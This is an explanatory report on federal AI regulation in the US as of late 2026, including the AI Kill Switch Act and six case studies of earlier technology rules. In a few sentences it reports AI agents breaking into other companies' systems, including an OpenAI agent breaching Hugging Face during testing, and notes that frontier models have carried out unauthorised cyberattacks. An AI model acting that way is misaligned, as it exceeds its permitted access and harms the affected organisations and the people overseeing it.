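# Can the US federal government regulate AI effectively, and does policymakers' expertise improve AI law?

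## What would it mean for federal AI regulation to be effective?

Federal AI regulation is the set of binding rules that the US national government makes for companies that build or use artificial intelligence. The debate in 2026 is mostly about rules for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and for frontier developers, the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers worry most about catastrophic risk from these models, a term that usually covers help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over a system.

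Those who think the federal government can regulate AI effectively point to older industries. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press) compares AI with cars: federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards, whereas AI companies largely police themselves. Sceptics reply that Congress is slow, that few of its members understand the technology, and that a bad rule would hold back an industry President Trump regards as vital to global competition. Others think lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle, because lawmakers are also divided over questions that technical training would not settle. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they cannot agree on whether federal law should override state law, or on whether to create a Senate committee for AI. *November 2026 US Tech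 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

### How a federal rule comes about

A federal rule usually begins as a bill. A member of the House or Senate introduces it, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees, whose members may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get past the referral. Both chambers must pass identical text, and in the Senate opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Bills lapse if they are still pending when a Congress ends, and the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

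When Congress legislates on technical subjects, it usually writes the main duty and the penalties, then delegates the remaining details to an agency to settle by rule. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July 2026, is a fairly typical case. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies that run the most powerful systems would have to preserve an ability to halt them, and the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules. Such rules settle details like how a company must demonstrate that ability.

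Agencies normally write rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, a procedure established by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its reasons. Anyone may then send written comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days, and the companies that would have to obey the rule often send the most detailed ones. Agency staff must consider the comments, answer the significant points and publish a final rule with an explanation. For rules with large economic effects, a White House office also reviews the estimate of costs and benefits. In a 2009 study of 16 rules, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that they took about four years on average and that the quickest took about one. An agency with a 90-day deadline would probably have to shorten the comment stage or skip it.

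Companies that object can then sue. A court can strike down a rule if the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it, missed a required step, or made a decision that was "arbitrary and capricious", the 1946 Act's phrase for one without an adequate explanation. A court can also strike down the statute itself if it violates the Constitution. In 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so vague wording in a new AI law is riskier than it used to be.

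States may also regulate AI companies unless federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption. Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from going further, and it can give either an end date. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a three-year preemption clause in the draft Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier models, would as introduced bar states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. Lieu has said he would reject a ceiling. The choice affects how effective federal regulation is, because a weak ceiling could leave the country with less protection than the states had already provided. Companies, however, complain that fifty sets of rules cost far more to follow than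 one.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute yet binds frontier developers on catastrophic risk. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the law up to 15 August, found no comprehensive federal AI statute. The Center Square, a news service, reported that no federal framework had left committee in either chamber, and on 4 December the Associated Press still described bills and drafts circulating without a clear consensus on what a final law should contain. General law still applies to these companies, and several states have passed their own AI laws. Federal testing is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance, according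 to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. The White House said on 3 August that it had completed its testing framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the metrics. Six companies also signed a one-page accord with the president on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary promise of audits, risk reviews and outside evaluation. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

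### A good text and a rule that works

People who call a law good or bad may mean its quality or its effectiveness, and a law can have one without much of the other. Quality is how well the law's text serves its aim, through clear terms, the right targets, enforceable duties, and the ability to last or to change. Effectiveness is how far the law changes conduct and reduces harm at an acceptable cost.

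In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of most trials of drugs and medical devices to post their results on a public register, generally within a year of completion. The law seems well drafted. It identified the responsible party, set the deadline and allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, and a detailed federal rule later cleared up most of the remaining doubts. Yet when Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report, in a 2020 study for *The Lancet*, they found that 41 per cent had met the deadline and 64 per cent had reported at all. The Food and Drug Administration had not fined anyone, so sponsors who understood the law could also see that nothing happened to those who ignored it.

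The National Minimum Drinking Age Act of 1984 is crude by comparison. Congress wanted fewer young people to die on the roads, so it withheld part of the federal highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The age limit applies equally to a careful 20-year-old without a car and a reckless one with a car. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1987, and every state had complied by 1988. A 2001 research review found that raising the drinking age reduced crashes in the affected age groups by a median of 16 per cent. Anyone could understand the limit, shopkeepers could check a buyer's age, and states had a strong financial reason to keep the law in place.

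An agreement without legal force can also change what companies do, at least for a time. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its internal models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that this work supports its commitments under the White House accord. It is hard to tell how much the accord contributed, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer and California had just sued OpenAI. No federal statute would stop OpenAI from ending the arrangement.

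### Six tests for a rule

Nobody can measure the effects of a bill before it becomes law, so anyone judging the current bills has to look for features that make success more likely. The six that matter most are whether a bill has the right target, whether it sets a clear duty, whether a body is able to enforce that duty, whether the law would survive in court, whether it can be revised, and how much it would cost.

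The Kill Switch Act shows how much a law's effectiveness can depend on which systems and incidents it covers. The bill applies to systems trained with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems a company offers to third parties, and only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as introduced might not cover the event that prompted it.

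The same bill meets the other tests unevenly. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is clear enough. The penalties, up to $2 million a day and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, would give the department real power, but the power to fine is of limited use without staff who can tell whether a shutdown mechanism works. Letting the department write the details should make the rules easier to revise, but it also gives companies more to challenge in court. On cost, spending by companies and government can be counted. The loss of useful products that a rule deters is much harder to measure, and opponents of regulation emphasize that loss most.

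Prabhakar and colleagues developed their framework to compare countries' entire AI policy portfolios, including statutes, budgets and voluntary guidance. It has 25 criteria, which evaluators divide into smaller items and score from 1 (provision absent) to 5 (provision fully specified). Most of the six tests have a counterpart in the framework.

| Test | Question | Nearest criteria in Prabhakar and colleagues |
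|---|---|---|
| Right target | Does the rule cover the systems and conduct that cause the harm? | Coverage of the AI lifecycle; range of risks |
| Clear duty | Can a company tell what it must do, and by when? | Clarity and specificity |
| Body able to enforce | Does an agency have the power, money, staff and access to find violations and act on them? | Institutional capacity and authority; enforceability |
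| Survival in court | Would the statute and the rules under it withstand a challenge? | No separate criterion; enforceability comes nearest |
| Ability to be revised | Can Congress or an agency update the rule in time? | Adaptability to technological advancements |
| Cost | Are the burdens proportionate to the harm avoided? | Resource requirements, in part |

They assess institutional capacity on four items rather than the single test of "a body able to enforce": a dedicated oversight body, its independence and legal authority, its resources and expertise, and formal coordination between agencies. Independence deserves its own item because a well-staffed agency can still soften its findings under political pressure, a worry that PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports about CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. On resources and expertise, a policy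 that only acknowledges the need for them earns a 2. A 4 requires dedicated funding and a mandate to include technical, legal and ethical specialists, and a 5 requires long-term protected funding with plans to recruit, keep and train them.

In their scores, Prabhakar and colleagues use "effectiveness" to mean design and readiness before anyone has observed an outcome, which is closer to what "quality" means above. They accept that a carefully drafted law can score well while officials barely enforce it, and the clinical-trials law would probably be such a case. They have not yet scored any country's full portfolio. Their protocol has evaluators mark an item "not scorable" when the evidence does not show whether a provision exists, and much of the unpublished federal testing framework would presumably get that mark.

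The weighting is more of a problem for anyone who wants to know how much expertise matters. By default, each of the five categories counts for a fifth of the total, institutional capacity is one of six criteria in its category, and resources and expertise is one of four items under that criterion. That makes the item worth 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120, of the overall score. Prabhakar and colleagues call equal weighting a transparent baseline and do not claim that every item has the same social value. Even so, a weighted average treats a missing capacity as a small deduction, even when enforcement depends on it. If an agency has no one who can recognise a violation, its penalties will have little effect, however highly they score.

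### Four kinds of expertise

People who complain that Congress "does not understand AI" conflate several kinds of knowledge. One of these is technical expertise, a working knowledge of how AI systems are built and tested and how they fail. It matters when a bill's sponsors decide which systems and events to cover, and again when agency staff design tests and interpret the results. Someone who had tested frontier models would know that dangerous behaviour can appear inside the company that builds them, before any customer has access, and would probably have questioned the Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident.

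Legal drafting is a separate skill. Each chamber of Congress has an office of non-partisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into statutory language. Their skill shows in the definitions, the grant of power to the agency and the preemption clause, and it matters most several years later, when a judge interprets the text.

Knowledge of regulatory design means knowing how instruments such as licences, audits, disclosure, fines and liability tend to affect behaviour, and how to choose between them. Committee staff need it to choose an instrument, and agency managers need it to plan inspections. The clinical-trials law fell short in this respect, even though the government had plenty of scientists in that field. The Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing may also reflect a judgement about regulatory design. Its drafters could have reasoned that companies will look less hard for faults if every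 fault they find in a test has to be reported to the government. If so, more technical knowledge would help them decide on the exemption but wouldn't settle the question.

Another kind of expertise is knowledge of the industry, including how companies earn money, organise their work and would respond to a rule. A threshold of $500 million in revenue from one system works only if someone can separate that system's revenue from the rest of the company's, and neither an engineer nor a drafter is likely to know how easily accountants can do that. Officials learn such things largely from the companies, which have an obvious interest in the answers, through meetings, testimony to committees and comments on proposed rules.

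### Information asymmetry and the pacing problem

Companies know more about their models than the government does, a gap called information asymmetry, and hiring experts does not by itself close it. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models. OpenAI offered its four outside assessors saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation required. Outsiders without such an agreement mostly see the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. A statute can narrow the gap with incident reporting duties, inspection rights and whistleblower protections, but the agency would still need people who can interpret the information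 it receives.

AI companies also lack some of the knowledge that policymakers are missing. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is becoming harder to understand why the models behave as they do. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that common safety tests, which ask a model a single question and count how often it refuses, may not show how it behaves in real use. If Congress had required those tests a year earlier, companies would now be legally obliged to run tests that a leading developer considers inadequate.

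That is a small example of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Two years ago, according to the Associated Press, the public knew AI mainly for looking up information and making images. Frontier models now solve long multistep problems and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A Congress lasts two years, and the rules in the Government Accountability Office's study took about four years to complete. The European Union has already passed a broad AI law and faces the same problem. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and by 2026 legislators had already revised the schedule for several of its duties on high-risk systems, according to Prabhakar and colleagues.

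The usual remedy is for Congress to state the aim broadly and let an agency update the details. This approach does worse on the other tests, because a broad grant of power is easier to attack in court and works only if the agency has capable staff. Precise statutory text gives companies clearer duties and judges less to interpret, but it becomes outdated sooner. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, wants to slow the technology instead, arguing that a pause would give Congress time to write high-quality legislation. The pause would first require an act of Congress or an agreement among the companies.

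## How well have past US technology rules worked?

Congress and federal agencies have regulated fast-changing technology many times without pausing its development. Six of those attempts are well documented, including what the rule-makers knew, what the rules required and what happened next. They concern online indecency, children's data, spam, sex trafficking, advanced chips and aircraft safety. Ignorance of the technology was the main problem in only one. In the other five, the people writing or applying the rules usually knew a fair amount about the technology, and the main problem was something else.

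### The Communications Decency Act (1996)

In June 1995 the Senate adopted an amendment by James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, to make it a crime to expose children to indecent material on the internet. It became the core of the Communications Decency Act (CDA), one of seven titles of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Justice John Paul Stevens noted in the Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) that committees had held extensive hearings on the other six titles, but members added the CDA's provisions after the hearings had ended or during floor debate. At the Senate's first hearing on the subject, held after the vote, Senator Patrick Leahy complained that his colleagues had acted "willy-nilly" after an hour or so of discussion. Congress also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its technical advisory office, in 1995.

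The Act set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending an "indecent" message to a person under 18, or for displaying "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it. It did not define "indecent". Publishers had a defence if they took effective steps to keep minors out, or if they asked for a credit card or an adult identification number.

Those defences depended on technology that most of the internet did not have. The trial court made 410 findings of fact, 356 of which the two sides had agreed on. It found that nobody could reliably establish the age of a person using email, newsgroups or chat rooms. A website could check credit cards only if it was selling something or paid a verification agency, and that expense would have forced many non-commercial sites to close. The government suggested that publishers could "tag" indecent pages for parents' software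 to block, but that software did not exist. One of the trial judges noted that the law would, perversely, have made little difference to commercial pornographers, some of whom already checked cards or passwords.

Twenty plaintiffs sued on the day President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act in 1996, and a week later a judge blocked its ban on indecent messages. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997 but left the ban on obscene material in place, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Congress passed a narrower law aimed at commercial sites in 1998, and the courts blocked it too, permanently in 2009. In 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. The Texas law covers far fewer speakers than the 1996 Act did, and age checks had become much more common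 by then. Congress's aim in 1996 was therefore not hopeless, but it had demanded from the whole internet something that only a small part of it could do.

The same Act contains one of the most durable pieces of internet law. In May 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's message about a brokerage firm, because Prodigy screened its message boards and so resembled a publisher. Four years earlier a federal court had cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not screen. Together the rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate. Two House members, Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, drafted a provision to fix this and offered it as a substitute for Exon's amendment, but Congress enacted both.

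Cox and Wyden's provision, known as Section 230, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith. One aim listed in *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* is to remove disincentives for companies to build filtering tools for parents. Like the indecency ban, Section 230 entered the bill without hearings, so the lack of hearings cannot by itself explain why the ban failed. Cox and Wyden wanted to undo a particular court ruling, understood how that ruling would change companies' behaviour, and left the technical choices to companies and parents. Their allies in the House correctly predicted that the Senate's approach would bring "a flood of legal challenges".

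Section 230 has lasted thirty years, but judges have had to decide much of what it means. Federal appeals courts now disagree about whether it protects recommendation algorithms, according to Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits treat a platform's automated recommendations as protected publishing, but the Third Circuit held in 2024 that TikTok could be liable for what its algorithm promoted. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 protects platforms from liability but not from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, object that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed early. Congress could settle these questions with an amendment but has not agreed on one.

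### The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998)

The lawmakers behind the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) had better information. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, gave Congress a survey that included 212 websites for children. The FTC found that 89 per cent of these sites collected personal information from children and that fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. Congress passed the law four months later.

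The main duty in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is fairly clear. A site aimed at children under 13 must tell parents what information it collects and get their verifiable consent before collecting it. A general-audience site has that duty only if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child under 13. An early draft also gave some rights to the parents of teenagers up to 16, but Congress dropped them after civil-liberties groups objected that teenagers would lose access to sensitive information they needed. The line at 13 was a compromise over how much say parents should have, and Congress could not have worked out where to draw it by knowing more about the technology.

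The knowledge test gave general-audience sites a reason not to find out how old their users were. Many set a minimum age of 13 in their terms and asked for a date of birth without checking it. In a 2011 survey of American parents in *First Monday*, danah boyd and three colleagues found that 55 per cent of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account, and most of the parents who said so had helped to create it.

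The FTC has won larger penalties over time. The app that became TikTok paid $5.7 million in 2019, Google and YouTube paid $170 million later that year (a fifth of it to New York State), and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, paid $275 million in 2022. The FTC could show that YouTube knew children were watching because the company had boasted to toy makers of its popularity with children aged 6 to 11. Still, the $170 million was about 0.1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company.

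COPPA is also a useful example of delegation, because Congress let the FTC update only part of the law. The agency could extend the definition of personal information, and it added cookies, location data, photographs and voice recordings in 2013 and biometric data in 2025. Congress wrote the age limit and the knowledge test into the statute, and neither has changed since 1998. Teenagers still have no equivalent federal protection, and Congress has never passed a general privacy law.

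States have filled part of the gap. *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* (Grande, 2026) reports that Meta reached a $17.1 billion settlement with states that claimed it had deliberately addicted children to social media. The settlement is about a hundred times the YouTube penalty. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills in June 2026, and a Senate committee advanced its own in August. The two packages differ on whether platforms should owe minors a duty of care, and the Senate sponsors called the House version "dead on arrival", according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*. These legislators have studied the subject for years and still disagree about how much to require of companies.

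### CAN-SPAM (2003)

By 2003, members of Congress knew without expert help that spam was a nuisance. FTC staff had just examined about a thousand spam messages and judged 84.5 per cent of them to be deceptive on their face or to advertise an illegitimate product. That finding should have worried anyone drafting a law that depended on senders' compliance, since most senders were plainly willing to break the law.

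The CAN-SPAM Act bans false sender information and misleading subject lines in commercial email. It requires marketers to include a postal address and to stop emailing anyone who opts out. A company may therefore send unsolicited advertising until the recipient objects. California had passed a stricter law in 2003, under which marketers needed consent in advance and recipients could sue for $1,000 per message. The California law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. CAN-SPAM took effect the same day and displaced state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, except where they dealt with falsehood or deception. Under the federal law, regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue, but ordinary recipients cannot.

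Congress also wanted a national do-not-email registry, modelled on the popular do-not-call list for telemarketing. It told the FTC to produce a plan within six months and to explain any technical or practical concerns. The agency researched the idea unusually thoroughly. For the FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), staff interviewed more than 80 people from 56 organisations and ordered seven internet providers, which together had over half the consumer market, to hand over data on spam. The agency also hired three academic computer scientists to assess the security of a registry independently. It received 7,147 public comments, but more than 6,000 were form letters from estate agents, so the number of comments was little guide to the quality of the idea.

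The FTC (2004) concluded that a do-not-email registry would fail because of how email works. The email protocol requires only the recipient's address to be accurate, so a spammer can falsify everything about where a message came from. Spammers would have used a list of individual addresses to learn which ones were real, and investigators would have had little chance of tracing them. A list that identified children's accounts could also have helped paedophiles to find children. A list of whole domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) would have had no effect, since spammers would have ignored it. Routing all marketing email through a central forwarding service could have badly damaged the email system.

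All five commissioners voted for the report, which recommended starting with authentication, a way to verify that a message comes from the domain it claims. If the industry did not agree on a standard, the FTC would consider making one compulsory. The FTC then promoted the industry's work and never created a registry. Engineers developed authentication standards over the next decade. In February 2024, almost twenty years after the report, Google and Yahoo began without any federal mandate to require those standards from anyone sending bulk email to their users.

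CAN-SPAM had little visible effect on the volume of spam. Symantec, a security company, estimated that spam made up 89 per cent of the world's email in 2010, though better filters kept most of it out of people's inboxes. The law did help recipients by getting legitimate marketers to add unsubscribe links. The expert report did more good, because it stopped Congress from making the problem worse with a registry. An agency seldom gets much credit for preventing a failure, since the public never sees it.

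### FOSTA (2018)

Congress aimed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) at one company, Backpage, which was then the largest site for advertising commercial sex. Backpage had repeatedly used Section 230 to defeat lawsuits by trafficking victims. A Senate subcommittee investigated the company for 20 months and reported in 2017 that its staff edited advertisements to hide signs that the person being sold was a child. Congress was therefore unusually well informed about the site when it passed the bill, by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate.

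FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years for aggravated cases, which involve five or more people or reckless disregard of sex trafficking. The law also made exceptions to Section 230 for civil suits over sex trafficking and for some state prosecutions, according to Reason (2021), a critic of the law.

The Justice Department used older laws to seize Backpage, FOSTA's main target, on 6 April 2018, five days before President Trump signed FOSTA. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had brought one case under the aggravated provision. They had charged the basic offence in an earlier case, but the judge acquitted the defendant of it. No court had awarded damages to a victim under the new provision, and judges had dismissed the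 only civil claim. Prosecutors said they had rarely used the law because it was new and could not reach earlier conduct, and because racketeering and money laundering charges already worked well. They had brought at least 11 cases against sites like Backpage since 2014, mostly using those older charges.

Many site owners moved their servers and domain names abroad, mainly to Europe, and the trade spread across smaller sites and social media. FBI officials told the GAO that they found it harder to identify victims, because Backpage had generally answered legal requests and foreign sites often did not. The GAO could not separate the effects of the seizure from those of the law. Congress could have anticipated some of this, because Backpage had become the market leader when Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 and buyers and sellers moved there.

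Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director responsible for the study, cautioned in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that three years might be too soon to call FOSTA useless, and noted that it allows longer sentences. Her caution is fair as far as prosecutions go, but the law also had a deterrent effect before anyone was prosecuted under it. Craigslist shut its personal advertisements in March 2018, before the president had signed the bill. Many of the people who lost that service had nothing to do with trafficking.

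### Export controls on AI chips (2022–2026)

The chip rules are the most technical of the six cases, and the officials behind them clearly understood the hardware. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip was handling. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

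Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its interconnect ran at 600 gigabytes per second, just fast enough for the control to apply. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. It then offered the H800, a version of the much more powerful H100. The H800 scored more than three times the processing threshold, but Nvidia could still legally sell it without a licence because its interconnect speed was below the other threshold.

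| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB per second) | Over both 2022 thresholds? | Over a main 2023 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

The rule was poorly designed because it required both conditions, so a manufacturer could escape it by changing whichever was cheaper to change. BIS fixed this in an October 2023 rule, summarised in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The bureau dropped the interconnect speed condition and controlled any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density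 reached 5.92, to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips instead. Sellers had to notify BIS about chips in a "gray zone" below those limits. BIS also expanded the licence requirement to 43 countries to discourage smuggling through third parties.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just outside both parts of the gray zone. Its score was about 2,370, below the 2,400 threshold for one part, and its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold for the other. BIS required a licence for it in April 2025, but the government relented three months later. Bills that define frontier models by the computing power used to train them also rely on numerical thresholds, and companies could design around those in the same way.

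BIS did best on speed. It rewrote its thresholds in a year, while an ordinary federal rule took about four years in the GAO's 2009 study. Congress has exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's public comment requirements and court review provisions, so the bureau can issue a rule first and take comments later. But a year was still long enough to matter. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

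Enforcement has been weaker. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024 to police all sensitive exports worldwide. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that little of the smuggling was visible.

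The Megaspeed case suggests that money was not the only constraint. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026.

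Some of the gaps were deliberate. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip with the same processing score as the H100 and more memory. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) explains that, after trade talks with Beijing, BIS also suspended for a year a rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The bureau knew what the chips could do, but the president and his advisers weighed trade and Nvidia's sales against the military risk and chose differently from their predecessors.

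The 2023 rule also left it unclear whether Chinese companies could rent time on advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia, because it barred exports to third countries only if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia to serve such customers. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS advised at the same time that renting computing power to Chinese firms for training AI was a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, but it did not ban such rentals in general.

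BIS finally addressed renting in an interim rule that took effect in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. In the units used for the earlier thresholds, that is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing providers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To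 Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a customer could apparently stay below it by renting 700 H100s at each of several unconnected centres.

The rule's legal basis is open to question. BIS had previously advised that supplying computing power was a service outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill to give it that authority, which has not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always prohibited renting out computing power in this way, which would mean that companies relying on its earlier advice had been breaking the law for three years. The bureau also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government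 was split over whether to issue it.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Expertise does not guarantee good regulation, even in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs engineers and test pilots, and it has certified aircraft since 1958. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, during a nine-year period in which no passenger died in a US airline crash. One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

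Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor on the outside of the fuselage. When that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Congress has long allowed the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to carry out some aircraft checks on its behalf. Aviation officials also call this delegation, though here an agency hands its work to a company. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first handed Boeing 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and that by November 2016 Boeing had 79. That year Boeing made MCAS much more powerful after flight tests, allowing it to move the tail's control surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing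 did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.

Boeing had strong reasons to present MCAS as a minor feature. House investigators found in 2020 that it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The engineers who knew most about the system worked for a company that would lose money if they raised an alarm. The investigators also found an internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure.

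The FAA also misjudged a risk that its own analysts had estimated. After the first crash, they calculated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

Congress had also made it harder for the FAA to withhold functions from companies' in-house inspectors, in a law signed on 5 October 2018, three weeks before the first crash. In December 2020, Congress changed course. It required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf, obliged manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, and banned interference with the inspectors' work. Members had the same technical facts available in 2018, but they tightened the rules only after two crashes changed the politics.

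### Sorting the failures

Most of these rules failed for more than one reason. The table below gives one reading of the main causes, and some entries are debatable.

| Rule | Ignorance of the technology | Vague or badly designed text | Weak enforcement | Political choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA indecency ban | Main | Main | | Contributed |
| COPPA | | Contributed | Contributed | Main |
| CAN-SPAM | Contributed | | Main | Contributed |
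| FOSTA | Contributed | | Contributed | Main |
| Chip controls | | Main at first | Main | Main since 2025 |
| 737 MAX certification | Contributed | | Main | Contributed |

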